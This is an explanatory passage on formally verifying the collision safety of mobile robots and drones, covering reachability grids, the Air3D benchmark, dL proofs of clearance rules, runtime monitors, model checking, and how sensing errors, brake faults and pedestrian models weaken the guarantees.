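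The value eventually settles at −0.2, but the true value is −0.125. The grid therefore gives a robot moving at 1.5 m/s a stopping distance of 1.2 metres instead of 1.125. Halving the spacing between speeds would halve the excess. This calculation always takes the gradient from the slower neighbour, because braking moves the robot toward lower speeds. Practical programs combine several neighbours on each side to get a more accurate gradient and add a little smoothing to keep the calculation stable.

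### The Air3D pursuit problem

The best-known test of such programs is Air3D, a collision problem with three state variables. Two vehicles drive at the same fixed speed and can only steer. The evader tries to avoid a collision and the pursuer tries to cause one, so the evader's turn rate is the control *u* and the pursuer's is the disturbance *d*. The state gives the pursuer's position (*x*, *y*) and heading θ as seen from the evader, which faces along the *x* axis. With both speeds equal to 5, the equations are

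rate of change of *x* = −5 + 5 cos θ + *uy*

rate of change of *y* = 5 sin θ − *ux*

rate of change of θ = *d* − *u*

The terms *uy* and −*ux* appear because the pursuer's relative position rotates when the evader turns. Turn rates range from −1 to 1, and the vehicles count as colliding when they come within 5 units of each other. Working out *H* shows that turning as fast as possible to one side or the other is always an optimal choice for each player. The tube stops growing after about 2.6 time units.

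Air3D is a good benchmark because it has an exact game-theoretic solution when the vehicles are identical. Mitchell computed about 240,000 points on the true boundary of the tube and compared them with his program's results. The average error was less than 3% of a grid cell, and the largest was about one cell. As he refined the grid from 50 to 159 cells per side, the largest error fell by just over half, from 0.45 to 0.21 units, while the cells shrank by more than two thirds. A simpler scheme that used only the nearest neighbours misplaced the boundary by more than two cells at worst. The two schemes differed mostly around a sharp edge of the tube.

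Mitchell and colleagues also tested the model on air traffic. They took speeds and turn rates from flight data and defined a collision as two aircraft coming within five nautical miles of each other. In about 1,600 cases from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, the model detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. This suggests that the simple model describes high-altitude flight well enough to be useful.

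### What a finite grid can certify

A numerical method is convergent if its results approach the true value function as the grid becomes finer, but the size of its error on any particular grid can still be unknown. Mitchell and colleagues designed their program to be accurate rather than to guarantee an over-approximation, and they note that "the error may be of either sign". The usual grid method is therefore not sound, even though the equation it approximates describes the tube exactly.

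The smoothing that keeps the calculation stable can make the result either too cautious or not cautious enough. For the braking robot, the graph of *V* against speed curves downward, so averaging neighbouring values lowers *V* and makes the result more cautious. In the valley in front of the pillar, averaging raises *V* and blunts the tip of the wedge. This may create false-safe states just inside the true tip, which the program labels safe although a drone there can no longer avoid a collision.

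Comparing two solvers is a useful check, but it does not bound the error. In *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) compared their solver with an established one. On Air3D, the two solvers' tubes differed by four cells out of about 11,200. On a pursuit problem with four state variables, their solver's tube was more than 7% smaller under the default settings, mainly because the solvers treated smoothing and the edge of the grid differently. With those settings matched, the difference fell to 0.6% or less. Such agreement is good evidence that neither solver has a serious bug, but both use the same numerical scheme and could share its errors.

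An engineer can allow for the error by treating every state as unsafe unless its value exceeds a margin, such as the width of a grid cell. This restores the guarantee only if someone has proved that the error is smaller than the margin. Other grid methods, based on viability theory, guarantee which side of the true boundary their answer lies on. Mitchell and colleagues note that these methods locate the boundary only to the nearest cell, so they need a finer grid for the same accuracy.

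### The largest safe set, for one layout

Apart from numerical error, the unlimited-horizon solution gives the largest safe set that the model allows. Forward propagation, by contrast, certifies only states from which one chosen controller works. The grid can also represent sets of any shape, including the wedge in front of the pillar, whereas a zonotope must be convex and symmetric. However, each added state variable multiplies the number of grid nodes.

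The solution also provides a control that keeps the robot safe, the *u* that achieves the maximum in *H*. Where the gradient exists, this control prevents the unlimited-horizon value from falling, whatever the disturbance does. The robot can follow any other controller while it is well inside the safe set, and needs the safe control only as *V* approaches zero. Many safety filters rely on this idea. A finite-horizon solution guarantees safety only until the horizon ends. With a horizon of half a second, even the robot that is 0.9 metres from the wall and can no longer stop in time has a positive value.

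All of this holds for only one arrangement of obstacles, because the calculation starts from their clearance function ℓ. When someone moves a chair, ℓ changes and the program generally has to solve the equation again. Solving for each obstacle separately isn't enough, because a state can be safe with respect to each one alone but unsafe when they are all present. Suppose the drone flies toward the point where two pillars touch, each with the same 0.5-metre collision radius as before. From one metre away, it could avoid either pillar alone with 0.29 metres to spare by dodging away from it. But that would take it toward the other pillar, and to get around both it would have to start dodging 3.08 metres away.

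Air3D avoids part of this difficulty by describing one vehicle relative to the other, so its solution applies wherever the pair is, as long as nothing else is in the way. Weekly and Bayen show that, for small models, a graphics processor can recompute the whole tube fast enough to keep up with changes while the robot is moving. Hu, Siu and Chen (2026), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Guided Search Framework*, compute one tube in advance for a known indoor map and another for a robot and a nearby person, and their route planner rejects any state in either tube. As with the two pillars, a robot in a state outside both tubes may be able to avoid either the walls or the person, but not both.

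## What can logical proof establish about a navigation rule?

Set propagation and Hamilton-Jacobi analysis usually work with particular numbers, so they have to be rerun if the robot's brakes or the room change. A logical proof can leave the braking strength, speeds and obstacle positions as symbols, so it can establish a general rule, such as a formula for the gap a robot needs before it may accelerate. André Platzer designed differential dynamic logic (dL) for such proofs, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks them.

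### The braking robot as a program

In dL, a robot is a hybrid program, which mixes ordinary instructions with differential equations. The robot that drives at a wall, now able to accelerate at *A* as well as brake at *b*, looks like this:

( (*a* := −*b* ∪ (?*safe*; *a* := *A*)); *t* := 0; {*g*′ = −*v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *v* ≥ 0, *t* ≤ ε} )∗

The sign ∪ means that on each pass the controller either brakes or accelerates, and it may accelerate only if the test *safe* succeeds. The part in braces lets time pass. A prime marks a rate of change, and the conditions after & end the motion before the speed becomes negative or the clock *t* exceeds the reaction time ε. The star means that everything repeats any number of times. The program does not fix which option the controller picks, so a proof about the program covers every controller that respects the test.

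The formula [*program*]*P* means that *P* holds after every possible run, and ⟨*program*⟩*P* means that at least one run leads to *P*. Safety for this robot is the statement

*g* > *v*²/(2*b*) → [*program*] *g* > 0.

In words, a robot that starts with enough room to brake never reaches the wall. Reaching the wall (*g* = 0) counts as a collision. A run may end at any instant, so the statement also covers the moments between control decisions.

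### Deriving the clearance rule

The test *safe* still needs a formula. In the worst case, the robot accelerates for the whole reaction time before it can brake. It covers *v*ε + *A*ε²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + *A*ε, from which it needs another (*v* + *A*ε)²/(2*b*) to stop. The sum is the clearance that the robot needs:

*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*).

At 1.5 m/s, with *A* and *b* both 1 m/s² and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the robot covers 0.32 metres and reaches 1.7 m/s before it starts braking, then takes another 1.445 metres to stop. It therefore needs about 1.77 metres of clearance, compared with 1.125 metres for a robot that brakes instantly.

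Mitsch and colleagues proved this rule for a controller modelled on the dynamic window approach, an obstacle avoidance method from 1997. The original method allows any speed from which the robot could stop in time if it braked immediately. A robot 1.2 metres from the wall at 1.5 m/s passes that check. If it coasts for 0.2 seconds before braking, it will be 0.9 metres away at the same speed and unable to avoid a collision. Attempting a proof exposes such an omission, because the proof fails without a term for the distance travelled before braking.

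The rule is stricter than necessary when the robot isn't about to accelerate fully. A refined version replaces *A* in the formula with the acceleration the controller is about to apply, and uses a separate formula when the robot would stop before its next decision. Coasting then requires 1.425 metres, so a robot 1.5 metres from the wall may coast but may not accelerate fully.

### What the prover checks

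The proof uses a loop invariant, a property that is true at the start and remains true after every pass through the loop. The invariant here is *g* > *v*²/(2*b*), which means the robot can still stop. With *b* = 1, the invariant holds in exactly the states where the value function from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, *g* − *v*²/2, is positive.

The prover must establish that the invariant holds at the start, that it implies *g* > 0, and that one pass preserves it. Only the last takes work. If the robot brakes, *g* − *v*²/(2*b*) stays constant. If it accelerates for a time *t*, the remaining gap *g* − *vt* − *At*²/2 must exceed the new stopping distance, (*v* + *At*)²/(2*b*). Rearranging this gives the clearance rule with *t* in place of ε. The required clearance is largest at *t* = ε, so a robot that satisfies the rule for ε keeps the invariant throughout the pass. Since each pass preserves the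 invariant, it holds after any number of passes, and the guarantee has no time horizon.

The remaining statement is about polynomials and must hold for all values of certain variables. A procedure called quantifier elimination can always settle such statements. For example, it turns "*x*² + *px* + *q* is positive for every *x*" into "*p*² is less than 4*q*". The procedure can become extremely slow as the number of variables grows, and it took up most of the computing time in the safety proofs by Mitsch and colleagues. KeYmaera X leaves this arithmetic to external solvers, so an engineer has to trust them as well. A small core program checks the other proof steps and accepts only those that the axioms of the logic permit.

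### Curves without solving the equations

The exact solution of the equations for a steering robot's position and heading contains sines and cosines, which quantifier elimination cannot handle. The prover can avoid the solution by using a differential invariant, a property that it can show persists by checking only rates of change.

Suppose the heading is an arrow with components *dₓ* and *dᵧ*, and the robot turns at a rate ω. The components change at the rates −ω*dᵧ* and ω*dₓ*, so the squared length of the arrow, *dₓ*² + *dᵧ*², changes at the rate −2ω*dₓdᵧ* + 2ω*dₓdᵧ*, which is zero. An arrow that starts with length 1 keeps that length, so neither component can exceed 1. The robot therefore cannot move along either axis of the floor faster than its speed *v*. However it steers, its displacement along each axis is at most the distance it has driven, and this bound is the only fact about the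 curve that the safety proof uses.

This shortcut makes the rule more conservative because it encloses the robot's possible positions in a square. The rule requires the clearance along at least one axis, so an obstacle on the diagonal has to be 2.5 metres away instead of 1.77. Tight turns make the rule even more conservative. Mitsch and colleagues describe a robot with a one-second reaction time that drives at 4 m/s around a circle 2 metres in circumference. It never gets more than 0.64 metres from where it started, but the rule counts the full 4 metres it drives. They proved another rule for such cases, which measures how far the obstacle is from the circle.

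Researchers are still extending the logic. *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance* (2026) adds control barrier functions, a type of safety certificate, but this addition is not yet implemented in KeYmaera X.

### When the obstacles move

An obstacle with top speed *V* can keep approaching until the robot stops. In the example, the robot needs 0.2 seconds to react and 1.7 seconds to brake. An obstacle moving at 1.5 m/s covers 2.85 metres in that time, which raises the required clearance from 1.77 to 4.62 metres. In general, the obstacle's motion adds *V*(*v*/*b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)ε) to the clearance.

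This clearance cannot rule out every collision, since an obstacle can run into a stopped robot. Mitsch and colleagues therefore prove several kinds of safety. Static safety means the robot never hits a stationary obstacle. Passive safety means no collision occurs while the robot is moving. Passive friendly safety also requires the robot to leave each obstacle enough room to stop, which adds *V*²/(2*b*ₒ) + τ*V* to the clearance, where *b*ₒ is the obstacle's braking strength and τ its reaction time. This last proof uses both operators of the logic, because every run of the robot must leave enough room and at least one run of the obstacle must end without a collision.

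The table gives the clearance required for each kind of safety at a robot speed of 1.5 m/s, with *V* = 1.5 m/s for moving obstacles that brake and react like the robot. The other columns show how much work each proof by Mitsch and colleagues took.

| Safety | Clearance | Lines of human guidance | Steps by the prover | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 1.77 m | 12 | 30,355 | 89 s |
| Passive | 4.62 m | 12 | 51,956 | 268 s |
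| Passive friendly | 6.04 m | 45 | 68,620 | 407 s |

The guidance is mostly differential invariants and simplifications of the arithmetic. The count of twelve lines leaves out the time it took to find the right rule and the right invariants, which Mitsch and colleagues call the most important insight in all their proofs.

Passive safety can make a robot very slow around people. If someone who might move at 1.5 m/s is 2 metres away, the robot may accelerate fully only if its speed is below 0.62 m/s. If the person is within 64 centimetres, a stationary robot must not set off at full acceleration. The limits are the same whether the person is approaching or walking away, because the model lets obstacles change direction instantly. They also apply to someone close behind the robot. For robots in lanes, Mitsch and colleagues proved a more lenient version, passive orientation safety, which makes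 obstacles outside the robot's field of view responsible for not hitting it.

They also proved versions that allow for bounded errors in position, speed and braking. For instance, if the brakes may lose up to a fifth of their strength, the static clearance grows from 1.77 to 2.13 metres. The proofs assume that a real robot stays within these bounds but don't show that it does.

### Every arrangement of obstacles at once

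The clearance rule applies to any arrangement of obstacles, whereas a Hamilton-Jacobi solution generally applies to only one. In the hybrid program, the controller tests its decision against an obstacle at an arbitrary position. The proof has to hold wherever that obstacle is, so it holds for the nearest point of the nearest obstacle in any room. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a version that tracks any number of moving obstacles individually, each with its own top speed. That proof needed an extension of dL that KeYmaera X did not support, so they used its predecessor, KeYmaera.

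The clearance rule uses the same fallback manoeuvre, full braking, for every obstacle, so if braking is safe with respect to each obstacle separately, it is safe with respect to all of them together. The drone between two pillars had no such shared manoeuvre, because it could not brake and dodging one pillar took it toward the other. However, the rule does not account for swerving, so a robot that could easily steer around a narrow post must still keep enough distance to stop in front of it.

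### Reaching the goal

None of these safety proofs shows that the robot reaches its goal. Mitsch and colleagues prove this separately, beginning with a robot alone on a straight line. They show that at least one run of its program brings it into the goal region and that no run overshoots. The region must be longer than *V*₉ε + *V*₉²/(2*b*), where *V*₉ is the maximum approach speed. This length is 0.225 metres at 0.5 m/s and 1.43 metres at 1.5 m/s. The proof replaces the invariant with a measure of progress, such as the number of control cycles the robot still needs at its current speed.

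They also prove that a robot can cross an intersection with one other vehicle without colliding. This requires the other vehicle to keep moving at some minimum speed, since it could otherwise stop in the intersection and never leave. The proof took 234 lines of guidance, compared with 12 for the proof of passive safety.

Both results establish only that the robot *can* arrive. A controller that obeys the rules could still brake at every opportunity and never arrive. For stricter controllers, which brake only when necessary, Mitsch and colleagues proved that the robot arrives before a deadline in every run.

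### From a proof to a monitor

The controller in the proof is a set of permitted decisions, but a real robot may run thousands of lines of unverified planning code. A runtime monitor can check each decision of the real software against the permitted ones. Stefan Mitsch and Platzer developed ModelPlex, which derives the monitor from the model. It starts from the statement that some run of the verified controller leads from the old measurements to the new ones. KeYmaera X then reduces this statement, by proof, to arithmetic that a robot can evaluate quickly.

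For passive safety, the resulting monitor always accepts full braking, accepts standing still if the speed is zero, and accepts full acceleration only if the clearance rule holds. It also checks that no obstacle exceeds its assumed top speed. Suppose a planner commands acceleration from 1.5 m/s with a person 4 metres away. The rule requires 4.62 metres, so the monitor rejects the command and the robot brakes.

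Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, extended this approach to machine code. Their robot must follow arcs from waypoint to waypoint within a tolerance and obey a speed limit at each one. Avoiding collisions then depends on a planner choosing safe waypoints. The safety proof took 279 user interactions and the proof that the robot can reach its waypoint took 589, but both leave parameters such as the tolerance and the reaction time as symbols, so nobody has to repeat them for each new robot of this type. Another tool, VeriPhy, compiles the monitor and proves the translation correct. KeYmaera X could not do this alone because, according to *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (2025), it cannot natively reason about ordinary program code, such as Java, whose integers can overflow.

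Bohrer and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated car with a tolerance of 1 metre. The automatic controllers' commands failed the check at most 4.7% of the time. A second check, on whether the car moved as the model predicts, failed much more often. With the gentlest controller, it failed about 4% of the time on a course with tight turns, at an average of 4 m/s, and 66% of the time on a course with wide curves, at nearly 30 m/s. The car brakes when this check fails, but the proof alone no longer guarantees the outcome. No safety violations occurred, but the theorem did not guarantee safety for most of the driving on the fast course.

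Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, applied a similar model to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. He had to redo the proofs because recent versions of KeYmaera X lack some commands used in the old proofs. He then ran 163 driving tasks in each of two simulators and checked the recordings afterwards. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, the car met all the conditions and reached its waypoint in 84% of the recorded stretches in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more realistic one. It never missed a waypoint in a stretch that met the conditions. This is encouraging because the theorem guarantees only that some choice of accelerations would reach the waypoint. Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work.

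### Searching a finite model instead

In model checking, a program explores every state of a finite model, without needing invariants from a human. If it finds a violation, it returns the steps that led there. The difficulty is representing a robot as a finite model. Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca*, modelled several mobile robots that share a floor, with rectangular outlines, laser scanners and a route planner. Every variable had to be a bounded whole number, a yes-or-no value or a fixed-size list of these, so they divided the map, the movements and the scans into discrete steps. The model checker then examined all possible orders of events for collisions and deadlocks, and found rare problems that ordinary simulation does not always reveal.

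The result covers only the scenario in the model, with its particular map and robots. It also depends on simplifications that a dL proof would have to justify. For example, Trinh and colleagues give the robot a fixed stopping zone, although they note that the stopping distance should depend on speed and braking. They also require each action to take more than twice the interval between scans, so a robot that scans every 0.2 seconds needs actions longer than 0.4 seconds. The number of states is another limit. One robot on a 100-by-100 grid with four headings has 40,000 states, and two robots have 1.6 billion combinations.

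A robot can check a small enough model while driving. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) put a purpose-built model checker on a small wheeled robot with a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap low-powered computer. The robot chooses among four tasks (two kinds of driving straight, plus turning left and turning right) and searches for safe sequences of two to four steps. The checker tries to prove that no safe plan exists, and any counterexample it finds is a safe plan. Chandler and colleagues support the method with experiments and informal proofs, which are weaker evidence than a machine-checked theorem about continuous motion.

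Finite models are better suited to mission decisions. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) models a robot that patrols a series of waypoints and measures radiation. The model has a battery level from 0 to 100 and three safety modes. Its transitions have probabilities, so the checker can also calculate how likely an outcome is.

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT, search for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic constraints, without listing every state. *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, by Ain, Kole and colleagues, uses one to check a drone's mission. The drone's policy is fixed, but the positions of obstacles and no-fly zones can vary within stated ranges, up to a maximum number. The solver looks for an arrangement and a flight that together violate the requirements. If it finds them, the engineer has a concrete scenario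 to study. If it proves that none exist, the mission meets the requirements for every arrangement within the bounds. Like the clearance rule, this proof covers many layouts at once, but it does not cover layouts with more obstacles than the maximum, or what the drone does between the model's discrete steps.

Some dL proofs can also be automated. In *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026), a program converts certificates based on Taylor models into dL proofs, which KeYmaera X then checks. Users don't have to trust the converter, because KeYmaera X would reject any invalid proof it produced. The test problems have fixed parameters and time limits of 7 to 20 units, so these proofs are less general than the proof of the clearance rule, which has symbolic parameters and no time limit.

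## What has to be true of the real robot and its surroundings?

The proofs in the earlier sections apply to a real robot only if the model allows for everything that the robot, its sensors and the people around it actually do. Research papers often state these requirements in a few lines. Köhler, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *An MPC framework for efficient navigation of mobile robots in cluttered environments* that a robot using their planner avoids every obstacle and eventually reaches its target. They assume that the robot can measure its state, that the equations of motion are exactly right, and that every obstacle is stationary and on the map. In their experiments, a small radio-controlled car steered between obstacles and reached new targets within two to three seconds. No real car obeys its equations exactly, so the planner evidently tolerates some error, but the theorem gives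 no bound on how much.

### The dynamics model

Anything the equations of motion leave out becomes part of the disturbance, which can make a proof impossible. Suppose the brakes of the robot that drives at a wall take 0.14 seconds to respond, like the car's hydraulic brake unit studied in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026). At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 21 centimetres before it starts to slow down, so its stopping distance rises from 1.125 to about 1.34 metres.

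An engineer who leaves the delay out of the equations has to treat it as a disturbance. For 0.14 seconds the model predicts braking at 1 m/s² while the real robot does not brake, so the disturbance must be allowed to reach 1 m/s². But a worst-case disturbance can stay at its maximum indefinitely, so in the model it can cancel the brakes forever and no distance from the wall is safe.

*Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, 2024) found a milder form of this effect on a six-joint robot arm. The simplest model described each joint by its position and velocity. A better one included a delay of one time step for commands and another for measurements, which raised the state dimension from two to five. The better model's reachable sets could be an eighth to a fifteenth as large, depending on the joint, and still cover the same recorded movements. Adding the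 controller's velocity estimation to the model made little further difference.

The model must also state what the motors and brakes can do, which is difficult. Braking force, for example, depends on friction, which changes with temperature, wear and dirt. A robot that brakes less strongly than its model assumes can hit the wall, as in the earlier example of a wet floor.

### Choosing the disturbance bound

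Engineers rarely know the right disturbance bound in advance, so they estimate it from measurements. They look for a reachset conformant model, meaning one whose reachable set at every moment contains every output the real robot could produce. If this set does not overlap the failure set, the real robot stays out of the failure set too.

The usual procedure keeps the model's equations and changes only the disturbance set. An engineer records many runs of the real robot and enlarges the disturbance set until every measured run lies inside the model's reachable set. Many disturbance sets satisfy this condition, so software searches for the one that gives the smallest reachable sets. If the disturbance set is a zonotope whose generators have fixed directions and adjustable lengths, the search is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly.

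Without disturbance, the braking robot slows from 1.5 m/s at 1 m/s² and travels exactly 1 metre in the first second. If the disturbance can change the acceleration by up to *w* either way, the model allows any distance within *w*/2 of that. Suppose the real robot travels between 0.97 and 1.06 metres in the first second of a series of tests. The largest deviation is 0.06 metres, so *w* must be at least 0.12 m/s². In the worst case the robot then brakes at only 0.88 m/s² and needs 1.28 metres to stop. If a later run on a wet floor covers 1.10 metres in the first second, *w* rises to 0.2 m/s² and the worst-case stopping distance to 1.41 metres.

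This kind of conformance concerns only where the robot can be at each moment, which is enough to prove that the robot never hits anything. Because the model does not have to reproduce any complete run, requirements about the order of events, such as entering a lift only after its doors have opened, need a stricter relation between model and robot.

Lützow and Urbano's group tried the procedure on a real car brake. They ran eight tests with dry, wet and corroded discs at different temperatures, and used six to choose the disturbance set. The other two runs also fell inside the model's reachable sets. However, the group says that useful guarantees would need far more tests, including some with different brake commands, since all eight used the same one.

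Test data can provide a probability of conformance for unrecorded runs, but no amount of it can prove conformance. The next floor may be wetter than any the robot has been tested on. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) write in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that exact conformance "cannot be certified from finite data".

The argument is surprisingly simple. Suppose the procedure adjusts *d* lengths using *n* runs, and then a new run arrives. If someone repeated the procedure with all *n* + 1 runs, at most *d* of them would determine the result, and removing any of the others would change nothing. The new run lies outside the original model only if it is one of those *d*. If all the runs come from the same conditions, it is no more likely to be one of them than any other run is, so the chance is at most *d*/(*n* + 1). On average, the model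 therefore covers a new run with a probability of at least

1 − *d*/(*n* + 1).

With five adjustable lengths, eight runs guarantee only 44% coverage on average, and 500 runs guarantee 99%. These averages are over all possible data sets, and an unlucky one can give a worse model. A related formula accounts for this risk. For a pendulum with five adjustable lengths, 500 runs are enough to guarantee 95% coverage with less than a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and 98% coverage takes about 1,160 runs. The method also worked on an industrial robot arm, where models based on 200 recordings covered about 98% of new ones.

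If a model has 98% coverage, a robot that brakes a hundred times a day could depart from it twice a day. Most of those departures would be harmless, since a run can leave the reachable set without coming near an obstacle, but the safety proof would not cover them. The formula fails when conditions change, for example when the robot moves to another building or a mechanic fits different brake pads. An engineer can then enlarge the disturbance set by a margin based on experience, but the statistical guarantee returns only after new tests.

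Liu suggests checking conformance while the robot runs and switching to a safe behaviour as soon as a measurement leaves the reachable set. This can catch a fault that shows up in ordinary driving. It is less useful for weak brakes, because if they first show up during an emergency stop, the robot is already braking as hard as it can.

### Sensing

A robot acts on its estimate of the state, and that estimate is always somewhat wrong. If the errors have known bounds, a proof can allow for the worst combination of them. The table shows how this allowance affects the braking robot when it measures its own speed as 1.5 m/s, as well as the effects of delayed and weakened brakes.

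| What the proof allows for | Smallest measured gap that is safe |
|---|---|
| No errors | 1.13 m |
| Measured gap up to 0.1 m too large | 1.23 m |
| Measured speed up to 0.1 m/s too low | 1.28 m |
| Brakes respond 0.14 s late | 1.34 m |
| Brakes up to a fifth weaker | 1.41 m |
| All four together | 1.92 m |

Each allowance looks acceptable on its own, but together they increase the required gap by 71%. The four errors are very unlikely to all reach their limits at once, but a worst-case proof has to cover that case.

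Cameras make the errors much harder to bound. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, adapt the differential game to this problem. In the standard game, the control player knows the true state. Lin and colleagues instead take a controller π that somebody has already designed and that acts on the estimate *x* + *e*, where *e* is the perception error. The control player then has no decisions left to make, and an opponent chooses both the error and the disturbance at every moment:

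*H* = min over *d* and *e* of ∇*V*·*f*(*x*, π(*x* + *e*), *d*).

The rest of the calculation stays the same, including the numerical error of the grid.

Their first example is a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from a wing camera's images. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on a set of test images from a flight simulator, then gradually widened the error bounds to cover more of them. The aircraft remained safe until the bounds covered 99.68% of the observed errors. At 99.7% the original controller failed, but other settings of its two parameters still passed.

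The figure of 99.68% is the probability that the error on a single image is within the bounds, not the probability that the aircraft stays on the runway. If the camera took ten images a second and the errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of the 200 images in a run had an error outside the bounds. A single bad image would probably do no harm, since the analysis already assumes that the error can always be at its worst permitted value. But consecutive images look alike, so large errors are likely to come in clusters, and a long cluster could push the aircraft off the runway.

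The second example is a rover on the Moon that drives at 1 metre per second in the dark. The possible error in each position coordinate grows by 10 centimetres per second. The rover can reset this error to zero by switching on its headlights, but they use a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues compute how long the rover can safely drive in the dark from each state, so the rover needs its headlights only when that time runs out.

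They also compared their results with random testing, using 10,000 simulated runs with random errors from every state on the grid. These tests missed many of the unsafe states. A likely reason is that random errors tend to cancel out, whereas worst-case errors keep pushing the rover in the same direction. More runs would hardly have helped, because the results had settled after the first 1,000.

An engineer can also start from the safety proof and work out which errors the robot could tolerate. The result is a perception contract, a condition on the estimates under which the rest of the robot is provably safe. For example, the robot whose controller starts to brake when the gap reads 1.2 metres needs 1.125 metres to stop. It is safe as long as the reading has fallen to 1.2 metres by the time the true gap is 1.125 metres, so the sensor can read up to 7.5 centimetres too high at that point.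 When the robot is 10 metres away, an error of a metre would not matter.

*Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Hsieh, 2023) applies this idea to robots that navigate with neural networks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10³⁶²⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and nobody can define mathematically which of them show a lane. Hsieh therefore treats the camera and the network as one component that takes the robot's true position and outputs an estimate of it. These estimates are easy to check in simulation, where the true position is known. Hsieh searches for a condition on the estimates that makes the whole system safe, then measures on simulated images how often the real network satisfies it. The examples include a vehicle that follows a lane and a farm robot that follows rows of corn. As with conformance, the result combines a proof with a statistical estimate, and it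 does not prove anything about the network itself.

Error bounds do not help if the robot fails to detect an obstacle. A laser scanner at shin height can miss a table top because its beam passes underneath. Proofs usually assume that the robot detects every obstacle. In Liu's experiments with simulated crowds, the robot received everyone's position and speed directly from the simulator, with an allowance for errors of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s. Liu and several co-authors wrote in 2017 that real systems for tracking people were not yet accurate or reliable enough, especially at estimating speed.

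Sensors also have a limited range, so the robot must be able to stop for anything that might be just beyond it. If the scanner reaches 4 metres and all obstacles are stationary, the braking robot can safely drive at up to 2.8 m/s. If a person might be walking toward the robot at 1.5 m/s from just outside the range, the limit drops to 1.7 m/s.

Occlusion, where one object hides another, brings that boundary much closer. If someone could step out from behind a corner 1 metre ahead and walk toward the robot at the same speed, the robot must not exceed 0.56 m/s. It has to slow down like this at every blind corner, even if nobody is ever there. The only ways to avoid slowing down are to assume that nobody will appear or to install extra sensors that can see around the corner.

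### Where other people and vehicles can go

The simplest prediction assumes only that a person has a top speed. This is easy to justify from human physiology, but the set of possible positions grows quickly. With a top speed of 2 m/s, roughly where walking turns into running, a pedestrian could be anywhere within 6 metres of their starting point after three seconds.

A limit on acceleration makes the set much smaller at first, because someone who is already walking cannot instantly reverse. Liu and co-authors combine a limit of 0.6 m/s² with the top speed. After *t* seconds, a person who started at 1.4 m/s must be within 0.3*t*² metres of where they would be if they had kept walking straight, and within 2*t* metres of where they started. The table compares the possible areas, without allowing for measurement errors or the width of the person's body.

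| Time | Top speed only | Top speed and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 12.6 m² | 0.3 m² |
| 2 s | 50 m² | 4.5 m² |
| 3 s | 113 m² | 20 m² |

The smaller sets depend on a questionable acceleration limit of 0.6 m/s². At that limit, a person walking at 1.4 m/s would need 2.3 seconds and 1.6 metres to stop, although most people can stop within a step or two. A limit of 3 m/s² would allow for such stops, but it would no longer exclude anything after 2.3 seconds.

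Liu and co-authors tested their model on video recordings of 420 pedestrians on a Zurich street. In 98.8% of 20,084 tests, the person stayed inside the predicted set for 1.6 seconds. Of the 241 failures, 229 involved people moving faster than 2 m/s and 12 involved people changing direction too quickly. They conclude that the model suits places such as factories, where rules can require people to walk and not to turn abruptly. However, the recordings show people walking down a street, and someone who suddenly notices a robot may well stop more abruptly.

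An automated car could never use a two-way road if it assumed only that other cars obey physical limits. A car can accelerate sideways at about 8 m/s², so an oncoming car could swerve into the next lane in less than a second. Set-based prediction therefore computes where other vehicles could go if they obey certain traffic rules, such as staying in their lane. These rules must first be stated precisely, and Liu mentions a project in which researchers and lawyers translated German traffic law, an international convention and court decisions into logic. If a vehicle breaks a rule, the program can drop that rule from its predictions, but by then a collision may be unavoidable.

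Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at the company Mobileye proposed in 2017, uses similar assumptions to define which car is to blame for a crash. Suppose one car follows another. The follower may accelerate at up to *A* during its response time ρ and then brakes at *b* or harder, while the car in front never brakes harder than *B*. If *v* is the follower's speed and *v*ₗ the leader's, the follower must keep a distance of at least

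*v*ρ + *A*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *A*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *v*ₗ²/(2*B*).

The first three terms are the clearance rule for a stationary obstacle, and the last is the leader's stopping distance. For two cars at 20 m/s, with a response time of 1 second, *A* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s², the required gap is 56.5 metres. Without the assumption about the leader's brakes, it would be 81.5 metres.

That saving disappears if the leader runs into a stationary lorry, because it then stops much faster than it could by braking. The follower may crash even though it kept the required distance. Under RSS it would not be to blame, which may matter in court, but this is a weaker guarantee than avoiding collisions. The guarantee also depends on the numbers chosen. The standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that safety models for automated driving should make about other road users, such as how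 hard they brake and how quickly they respond, but it does not set the values.

### The freezing robot

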